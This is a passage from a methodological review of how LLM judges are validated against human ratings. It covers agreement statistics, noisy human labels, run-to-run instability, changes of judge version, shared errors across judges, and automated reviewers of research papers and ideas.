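A judge can also rank systems well while making many mistakes on single items. Suppose system A gives the better answer on 60% of 1,000 prompts, and the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time regardless of which system wrote it. The judge will prefer A on an average of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the prompts, which is enough to rank A first more than 99% of the time. This is the best argument for using an imperfect judge on a leaderboard, and it explains how a benchmark can reproduce a human ranking without a very accurate judge.

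The argument assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever system gives the better answer. Suppose A's answer is better on 60% of prompts, but the judge favours B's style and picks the better answer 60% of the time when it is A's and 80% of the time when it is B's. The judge is still right on 68% of the prompts, almost as often as before, but it prefers A on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44% of them, so B wins. Adding more prompts makes this wrong result look more certain. A high τ on one set of systems is therefore limited evidence about a new system whose style the judge may favour. A ranking can also change when researchers switch to another judge.

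Reporting several correlations does not always add evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch show that for yes/no labels, tie-adjusted Kendall's tau, Spearman's correlation, Pearson's correlation and two other common coefficients all give the same number. Kappa equals that number when the judge and the human accept the same share of items, and is closer to zero otherwise. The papers in their audit that listed several correlations, however, mostly did so for graded scores, where the coefficients do differ, so this redundancy was not common in those 24 papers.

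### The human labels are measurements too

The statistics above are all calculated as if the human label were correct, but human raters often disagree. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, two raters on MT-Bench agreed only 63% of the time. If chance agreement is one third, κ is about 0.44. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench had κ values between 0.38 and 0.51, which is close to the agreement between two people.

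Noisy labels can also hide real differences between judges. Three OpenAI models released between 2024 and 2026, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored almost the same on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46). On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, they scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61.

The quality of human labels is often hard to judge. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) screened 9,172 language-processing papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 1,891 in which people evaluated long generated texts. They read 284 of these in full and checked each for 20 details that someone would need to repeat or interpret the human evaluation, such as who the annotators were and how the authors resolved disagreements. Only about half gave the evaluation guidelines or explained the choice of qualities to evaluate. Very few included an advance calculation of how many ratings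 were needed, or reported the statistical uncertainty of their results. The counts are generous, because a paper received credit for giving any information on a point.

Missing guidelines are a particular problem for judge validation. If nobody knows how the human raters defined fluency, nobody can give the judge the same definition, and a low κ might mean only that the two were answering different questions. (Reading papers is itself a judgment task. In a trial on five papers, the annotators whom Mei and colleagues had trained matched the lead authors on 81% of yes/no questions, with a κ of 0.51.)

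Human evaluations can also contradict each other. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines cases where two teams repeated the same human evaluation and reached conflicting conclusions about whether the original result held up. Several LLM judges then did the same evaluation. In each case, the judges agreed strongly with each other and with one of the repetitions, and disagreed strongly with the other. Whether a researcher accepted or rejected the judges would therefore have depended on which repetition they used to validate them.

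When human results conflict, Huidrom and Belz propose using LLM judges as a sanity check to suggest which result to believe, provided that the judges agree with each other and clearly match one result. This is a reasonable hint about where to look for a mistake, but it can't establish which result is correct, because language models may share a bias that happens to match one group of raters.

On some items, people disagree without anyone having made a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate when many items have more than one correct rating, because the item or the criterion is ambiguous or because the raters have principled differences. For example, a person asked to label a joke "offensive" or "not offensive" may be able to defend either label but has to pick one. If the judge picks the other,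 equally defensible label, the difference counts as an error. Letting raters mark every label they consider defensible would avoid this. Guerdan and colleagues found that how researchers ask for ratings, how they combine them, and which agreement measure they use can all distort the result of a validation.

### Could the judge replace one of the annotators?

When people disagree with each other, a fairer standard than perfect agreement is whether the judge agrees with a group of annotators as well as one of its members does. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, checks this statistically. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items.

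Suppose the annotators are Anna, Ben and Carla. The researchers set Anna's labels aside and, for each item, check whether her label or the judge's is closer to Ben's and Carla's. They calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as Anna, and the share on which Anna did at least as well as the judge. They then test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Anna's share minus a margin ε. They include the margin because the judge is cheaper and faster, so it may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. The researchers repeat the process with Ben set aside, and then with Carla. The judge passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the annotators.

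The test is useful because it gives a pass or fail, whereas with κ, readers have to decide whether a value such as 0.6 is good enough. But the result depends on the margin and on the annotators. Careless annotators are easy to match, so a judge could pass when compared with them and fail when compared with experts. Passing also shows only that the judge could replace one person in a group. Researchers often use it to replace the whole group, which leaves no one to outvote it when it is wrong.

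He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied similar reasoning to software engineering, where LLM judges rate things like the readability of code. The papers they reanalysed had combined the ratings of several people into one label per item. He and colleagues used the median as this pooled label. Pooling removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so a judge compared with the pooled label has an easier task than a person compared with another person. To correct for this, He and colleagues also compared each human with the median of the others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic like κ that also works for more than two raters and counts a near miss as less serious than a large one. For the best judge in each original study, four of their nine comparisons were:

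| Task and judge | Judge with pooled label | Humans with each other | One human with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code (Mistral Large) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Whether a commit message explains the reason for a change (GPT-4) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Whether a commit message describes the change itself (GPT-4) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Content of summaries of Java code (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

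(A commit message is the note a programmer attaches to a code change.) On the fairer comparison, the judge falls behind the humans on both readability and the reasons for a change, though the readability gap was not statistically significant. It seems to beat them on both if it is instead compared with how well the humans agree with each other. The judge scored below the human baseline in all nine comparisons, but the size of the gap varied greatly. On the reasons for a change, GPT-4 was nearly as good as a person.

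He and colleagues also looked separately at the items on which the raters disagreed most. For the content of code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an agreement of 0.41 to 0.45, against roughly zero for the humans. This gap makes GPT-4-turbo look far better than people at judging content, but the researchers had selected these summaries because the human ratings conflicted, which guaranteed low human agreement. They did not use the judge's ratings in the selection.

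To see how much this mattered, the researchers put a person in the judge's place. They held out one of the three raters, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as the judge. The human judge also appeared far better than people, with a lead of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Its apparent superiority on disputed summaries therefore doesn't show that it judges them better than a person would.

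All six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of the commit messages when rating how well each message described the change, and to 21% when rating how well it explained the change. A single agreement figure averages these clear cases with many on which the raters were far apart. He et al. recommend reporting agreement separately for clear and disputed items, keeping human review for the disputed ones, and publishing each person's ratings so that others can redo the comparison.

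Newer models did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original study's best judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. The main exception was readability, where two methods that combine several judgments from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.40 for a held-out human. With only 124 pieces of code, neither lead was statistically significant in the main analysis, though the larger was significant in a follow-up check.

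## Repeating a published comparison with the same judge and with another

A validation study usually compares human judgments with one set of the judge's verdicts. Anyone who repeats the comparison later gets a new set, from the same judge if it still exists or from a different one if not. The same judge can return different verdicts the second time, though rankings of whole systems often stay the same. Replacing the judge changes the results much more than rerunning it does.

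### Why identical requests can get different verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks among them, and at temperature zero it always picks the one with the highest score. Researchers who want a repeatable judge set the temperature to zero and "pin" the model, which means requesting a fixed version rather than whichever one the provider currently offers. In principle, the same input should then always produce the same verdict.

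In practice, a judge given the same input twice often doesn't produce the same output, probably because of how providers run the models. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine kept only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because it would round down each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the judge may write a different explanation and reach a different verdict.

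Two other mechanisms may contribute. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware. Ayyagari treats all of these causes as hypotheses, because a customer who sees only the output can't trace a changed verdict to its source.

Zhu and Zhang (2026) provide some direct evidence on batching in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They had an open model repeatedly rank the same sets of ten candidate solutions on a self-hosted server, using software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. With no other traffic, two runs produced the same full ranking 98.7% of the time, counting only well-formed replies. With eight other streams of requests running, this fell to 89.3%, close to the 74% to 88% they measured on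 commercial services. Heavy traffic can therefore cause instability of this size, at least on one model and one server, but whether it is the cause on commercial services is unknown.

### Ten runs with four judges

Ayyagari measured how much this matters for two popular benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a baseline model's answers, ten times each at temperature zero. The answers stayed the same throughout, so only the judge's verdicts could vary. The flip rate is the chance that two runs of the same comparison give different verdicts:

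| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The changes were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs picked at random differed about 40% of the time. If one run differs from the other nine, 9 of the 45 possible pairs differ (20%), while a 7–3 split gives 21 differing pairs (47%). Most of the unstable comparisons were therefore close to evenly split, and only about a quarter had a single run that differed from the rest.

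These rates depend on the set-up. Ayyagari did not stop the provider from returning stored answers to repeated requests. Stored answers would make a judge look more consistent than it is, and may partly explain Haiku's very low rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and a larger one might have made its verdicts more or less stable.

Most of the noise cancelled out when Ayyagari averaged the verdicts into a leaderboard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. No model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Further down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which had AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, swapped places in four of the ten runs.

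The rankings from other judges were less stable. With Sonnet 4.5, any two runs on Arena-Hard had at least an even chance of producing different top threes. A judge with a low flip rate can still produce an unstable ranking if the systems are close enough. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but its top five differed in more than a third of the pairs of runs because the fifth and sixth models were nearly tied.

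Rerunning the judge also doesn't address the choice of prompts, which is a larger source of uncertainty. Ayyagari estimated how much the rankings would change with a different sample of prompts. On Arena-Hard with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate statistically. The number would have been the same with a judge that gave identical verdicts on every run.

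Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings one would expect to hold, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro ranking above the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Twelve held in every run of the main judge. Of the other three, only the Llama pair failed because the verdicts changed between runs. The judge ranked the other two pairs the opposite way every time. The 15 orderings came mostly from how companies position their own models and from public leaderboards, and two were Ayyagari's own guesses. None was a published finding that Ayyagari set out to repeat, so 12 out of 15 isn't an estimate of how many published comparisons would give the same result if rerun.

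Verdicts vary far more when researchers leave random sampling on. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three open models as a judge three times with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.27 and 0.56. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons.

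Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning sampling off makes judges agree less with people. Their results on SummaC, where a judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, support this only weakly. Without sampling, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is about as much as it normally varied between runs, or less. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

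### Ranking candidates that are almost tied

Zhu and Zhang report the most alarming result from rerunning a judge, but much of it is due to the solutions being ranked, which were unusually close. They had planned to study whether a language model can tell from a partly finished solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer will be correct. They preregistered the study, fixing the methods and pass marks before collecting the data. One requirement was that the judge rank four solutions to the same problem in nearly the same order when asked again in the same session, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90, but the median was 0.40.

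The paper counts 52,988 request attempts, but this result is based on only 31 groups of four solutions. The judge gave each solution a probability of being correct, and the researchers ranked the solutions by that probability. The probabilities changed little between runs, with a median change of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even a tiny change could alter the order. The smallest gap between two solutions in a group was typically about 0.0000000003, and in 12 of the 32 groups at least two solutions were exactly tied. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were correct or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank.

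More repetition would not have fixed this. Zhu and Zhang simulated the study with up to 500 yes-or-no judgments per solution, and it failed the 0.90 requirement in all 500 simulated attempts, because averaging reduces noise but can't create a difference between tied candidates. They acknowledge that their choice of problems made the candidates so close, and that judges in ordinary use may not face the same difficulty.

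Their second test used a different set-up, in which the judge ranked ten candidates in a single reply. The researchers sent the same 100 requests on two consecutive days. The full ranking was the same in 78 cases, short of the required 99. Most changes were small. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all candidate pairs kept their order. This judge would therefore be fairly stable for a paper that reports only the best candidate, but not for one that relies on the whole ranking.

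The one-day gap made almost no difference. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests several times on each of two days, the rankings matched 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days. A second round over five days gave almost the same result. Agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across models from four providers. The version information returned with the replies did not help predict changes. One provider returned the same detailed build identifier every time, yet about 12% of its repeated rankings differed.

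### Judges that change or disappear

Researchers can repeat a comparison with the same judge only while the provider still offers that model. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the platform retired the older one during the study.

The same thing happened in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of 12 judges that graded student essays. The provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it graded the English ones. Sunkavalli regularly resubmitted the same 12 essays to each judge, and noticed the problem when all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed.

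A refusal is easy to notice. A changed grading standard is harder to see if the judge goes on returning plausible scores. Sunkavalli had old and new versions of several judges grade the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed in all five comparisons by more than chance would explain:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
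|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a team graded last year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, it could report a 133-point drop even if the writing was just as good. Correlation with the human scores would not reveal the problem, since it was 0.51 for the older version and 0.53 for the newer one. Weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, did fall, from 0.36 to 0.25. A simpler check is to have both versions grade the same essays and compare the scores. Sunkavalli estimates that 20 essays would be enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift would take about 100.

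All the judges in that study ran on one commercial platform, so some of the change could come from the software that serves the models. The effect on someone using the judge is the same whatever the cause.

Using a new version of the judge can also reorder systems. When Ayyagari ranked the ten models on Arena-Hard with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and then with Sonnet 4.6, about 5 of the 45 pairs changed order.

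### The same systems with a different judge

Results differed more between judges from different companies. Of the 12 expected orderings that held in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 8 also held in every run of all the other judges that Ayyagari tested on them. This standard is strict because an ordering fails after one contrary run. If the majority of a judge's runs decides the winner, 10 of the original 15 orderings hold for every judge.

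In one of the failures, Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the models being tested. It ranked itself above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Gemini may have favored its own answers. But a length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have differed in how they treated unfinished answers. The same problem affects the overall comparison between judges on Arena-Hard, where Kendall's tau between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 was 0.64. On AlpacaEval, where few answers were cut off, it was 0.96.

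Ayyagari had no human votes to show which judge was closer to people's preferences. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used 4,000 comparisons of nine systems from Chatbot Arena, and each comparison came with one user's vote. Five judges from three companies judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie when the two verdicts conflicted.

Han and Kim tested the argument that judges can be wrong on many individual items and still rank systems well. They preregistered a prediction that the median kappa would be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67.

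| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Clear winners that matched the human winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

The last column covers 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a statistically clear winner. Some judges produced no clear winner for some of these pairs, so the totals differ.

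The optimistic view was right for two of the judges. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30, yet it ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as the voters did. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's judge in the study, put 15 of the 36 in the opposite order. A researcher without human votes could not easily have known which of these judges to trust. Choosing by price would not have helped, since two low-cost models matched the voters better than the larger Claude models did.

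The way Han and Kim handled ties lowered the kappa values. They left out battles in which the user voted for a tie but kept the judges' ties, which made up 12% to 22% of the verdicts and automatically counted as disagreements. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may also have contributed to its low result. Because there are only nine systems, reversing the order of just four pairs is enough to move tau from 0.89 to 0.67.

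Judges also differed in which companies' systems they favoured. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the two larger Claude models scored their own company's systems higher than the voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's systems lower. GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems over OpenAI's. Such preferences can change a ranking. For example, the voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges placed it fourth.

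Collecting more verdicts does little to correct a preference of this kind. Twenty-five verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to reliably identify the winner on 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human winner. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably identify the winner on 16 of the 23 pairs, even with the largest available samples of up to 100 verdicts.

### What agreement between two judges adds

A researcher without human labels might check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs using the three low-cost judges. On average, a single judge's clear conclusion matched the human one 80% of the time. When two judges reached the same clear conclusion, it matched the human one 90% of the time.

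All of that gain came from removing GPT-6 Luna's mistakes. On its own, Luna reached 14 clear conclusions, seven of them wrong, and requiring Haiku to agree removed six of those seven. But the two judges agreed on a clear winner for only 8 of the 23 pairs, and one of those eight was wrong, whereas Haiku alone had been right on 22 of 23. Requiring agreement therefore discarded most of Haiku's results without improving on its accuracy.

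Using the two good judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, together did not change the accuracy. Each judged 22 of the 23 pairs correctly, and both made the same mistake on the remaining one, so they agreed on every pair.

Disagreement between two judges is therefore a useful warning that one of them may be bad. Agreement is much harder to interpret, because two judges can agree when both are good or when both have the same bias. The evidence that a second judge helps even in this limited way is thin, since it depends on one poor judge. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, which they disclose and attribute to logistics.

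### Errors that judges share

Judges often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. In battles where all three low-cost judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time. Han and Kim calculated that this would happen only 3.5% of the time if each judge disagreed with the human vote independently of the others.

However, each battle had only one human vote, and most people might have voted differently. Suppose 15% of users picked an answer that almost everyone else would consider worse. Three perfect judges would then all disagree with the vote in those 15% of battles, whereas if their disagreements were independent, all three would disagree in only 0.3% (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15). The judges would appear to share a bias even though the unusual votes caused the disagreement. The data can't separate these explanations. But once Han and Kim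 combined the votes for each pair of systems, the judges shared only one wrong conclusion, which suggests that unusual votes explain a good part of the shared disagreement.

The same uncertainty affects an analysis by the Arena team, which runs the website. Han and Kim report that in it, twelve models judged 1,460 more recent battles. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the user had voted for it only 60.6% of the time.

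Several human ratings per item make it easier to tell shared bias from unusual votes. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. They had five language models rate the same answers and compared three kinds of correlation:

| What the raters assessed | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
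|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Two judges agreed with each other about acceptable language as much as two people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% as much. This suggests that the judges shared a standard that differed from the human one, since judges that were simply noisier than people should have agreed less with each other too. On checkable requirements, a judge and a person agreed 88% as much as two people did.

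Mukherjee and colleagues also found that averaging more judges moves the result closer to the judges' shared view, but no closer to the human view. This matters because researchers often use panels of judges in the hope that the judges' biases will cancel out.

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

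Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. They first asked the same model several times with sampling on and took the majority verdict. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the votes' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for models from the company MiniMax. Their formula accounts for this correlation by treating some items as so easy that nearly every vote is right and others as so hard that nearly every vote is wrong. At a correlation of 0.7, the majority of the three votes in the example above would be right only 70.4% of the time.

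The formula predicted the panels' accuracy with a typical error of less than one percentage point, while assuming independent votes gave typical errors of 8 to 9 points. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict, so mixing companies didn't make the errors independent. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, below the 0.89 of the two best judges. A panel can still protect a researcher who might otherwise have picked GPT-6 Luna, but it is a poor substitute for finding out which judge is good.

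### Upgrading the judge

Replacing a judge with a newer or larger model brings uneven benefits. Yang, Hou and Yang tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the 4-billion version raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62% and produced a smaller gain on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. None of the other 16 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a statistically reliable difference after correction for the number of tests, and none of the MiniMax upgrades did so even without the correction.

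These tests could have missed small improvements. But on PandaLM, a broader set of human-labelled comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest one (77% against 78%). No single judge was best on every dataset. If an upgrade helps on one task, that is therefore weak evidence that it will help on another.

Better judges showed less position bias. Swapping the order of the answers on LLMBar changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The newest MiniMax model was at the upper end of that range, so upgrading the judge doesn't remove the need to test both orders.

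### A task where the choice of judge hardly mattered

Sometimes researchers can replace the judge with little effect. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of facts, such as the songs by one artist that received a particular nomination. A program splits the model's answer into items and matches them to items in the reference list. The judge decides only whether the two items in each match mean the same thing. The program marks any unmatched item wrong without using the judge.

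The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.965 with human scores on 571 answers. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then had three smaller judges rescore one model's answers to all 9,045 questions. The scores from any two judges had a rank correlation above 0.96 and differed on average by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge with 4 billion parameters gave nearly the same scores as the original judge, which has 120 billion.

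This test compared scores on individual answers from one model and did not check whether a ranking of different models would stay the same. The judge's decision was also much narrower than choosing the better of two chatbot answers, because a reference list and a matching program leave little room for the judge's own standards.

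## Published evaluators tested against human experts

The judge in ListQA makes only a narrow yes-or-no decision. Grading a research idea is harder because there is no reference answer, experts often disagree, and it may take years to find out whether the idea was good. Researchers still use LLM judges for this, mainly to evaluate systems that propose ideas or write whole papers. Several teams have compared these judges with experts. Some found that the judges performed close to chance, while others found that they agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other.

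### The AI Scientist's reviewer

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) described a system in *The AI Scientist* that generates machine-learning ideas, runs the experiments and writes them up for less than $15 a paper. They also built an automated reviewer to evaluate the papers. It gave GPT-4o the text of a paper and the review guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. GPT-4o wrote five reviews, with five rounds of self-correction, then combined them in the role of a senior conference reviewer. The reviewer produced scores, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject.

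Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, another leading conference, whose decisions are public. GPT-4o's own decisions matched ICLR's about 70% of the time, but rejecting every paper would have matched them 59% of the time, and GPT-4o rejected about three quarters of the papers that ICLR had accepted. The researchers therefore replaced its decisions with a rule that accepted any paper scoring at least 6. With this rule, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. The claim of human-level accuracy is based on this comparison.

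The human figure came from a different experiment. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions independently, and the 66% describes how well one committee's decisions matched the other's. Nobody measured how well people could predict the ICLR decisions. The two sets of papers also had different acceptance rates, which affects the paper's further claim that the LLM reviewer had a "superhuman" F1 score (0.57 against 0.49). F1 combines the share of good papers a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. With the same error rates, it rises when a larger share of the papers are good. If the NeurIPS committees had made errors at the same rates on the ICLR papers, their F1 would have been about 0.56.

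Lu and colleagues also compared scores. The automated reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.14. But an average is easier to match than a single reviewer, as with the pooled labels in software engineering. If single raters have a correlation of *r* with each other, one more rater like them should have a correlation with the average of *k* raters of

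r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

With three reviewers per paper and *r* = 0.14, this gives 0.21, slightly better than the automated reviewer's 0.18.

The result also depended heavily on the model. When making the decisions itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of those that ICLR had accepted.

In the test, a tuned GPT-4o reviewer predicted conference decisions better than chance, perhaps about as well as a person. However, the test used papers written by people, and Lu and colleagues then used the reviewer on papers written by their system. When they examined one of those papers closely, they found that the reviewer had only partly identified what they considered the paper's real shortcomings.

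### The same reviewer on untested ideas

A month later, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested the LLM reviewer on ideas that nobody had carried out, which it was not designed to judge. They had 49 natural language processing researchers write project proposals and an LLM system write proposals on the same topics. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the LLM system had written each one. They produced 298 reviews, about two per proposal.

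Si and colleagues tested whether LLM evaluators could distinguish the quarter of proposals with the highest average scores from the quarter with the lowest. Each evaluator scored all the proposals, and a score above its median counted as a prediction that the proposal was in the top group. Random scores would be right 50% of the time, since half the proposals were in the top group.

| Evaluator | Correct |
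|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o, scoring directly | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring directly | 51.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs | 53.3% |
| Human reviewers | 56.1% |

The AI Scientist's reviewer scored 12.8 points below the human score, while the best LLM evaluator scored only 2.8 points below it. One likely reason for the gap is the underlying model. All three evaluators that used GPT-4o scored at or below chance, and both that used Claude scored slightly above it. The AI Scientist's reviewer also followed guidelines for finished papers, which cover criteria such as the soundness of results, but proposals have no results.

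Much of the difference could also be luck. The LLM percentages are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests a test of about 60 proposals. If so, the AI Scientist's reviewer got 26 right and the best LLM evaluator got 32, compared with 30 expected by chance. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so none of the LLM evaluators differed detectably from chance.

The small gap is also slightly misleading, because the human figure comes from a harder test. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers in half and checked whether one half could predict the other half's top and bottom groups. With about two reviews per proposal, this usually meant one person predicting another, while the LLM evaluators had to predict the average of all the reviewers.

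Still, the experts' 56.1% agreement is a low standard for comparison. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66% of the time at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024. Random guessing would score only six points below the experts on these proposals, so an LLM could not easily have scored far below them.

The first author also chose 49 of the LLM's ideas by hand. Only 17 of them were among the 49 that Claude's comparisons had ranked highest, and the hand-picked set tended to score better with the reviewers on every measure, which suggests that the evaluator missed some of what the reviewers valued. These results are for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now long out of date.

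### Scientists rating ideas based on their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The researchers took the research question from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses to answer it. They sent each preprint's authors five of the hypotheses. The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue it. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

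Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research (an OpenAI model that can search the web), rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions. None of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists often gave very low scores to ideas they thought weak. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

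This clustering makes the scores unusable for deciding whether an idea is good enough, but it doesn't by itself explain the low correlation. If a scientist gives two ideas a 2 and an 8 and the judge gives them a 6 and a 7, the judge still ranks them in the same order. Clustering harms the ranking when the judge gives both ideas the same score, as the next test shows.

Bao and colleagues assembled 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the same scientist had rated one higher than the other. They tested the judges in two ways, by comparing the scores that a judge had given separately and by asking it directly which hypothesis was better. For novelty, the judges picked the same hypothesis as the scientist this often:

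| Judge | From separate scores | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |

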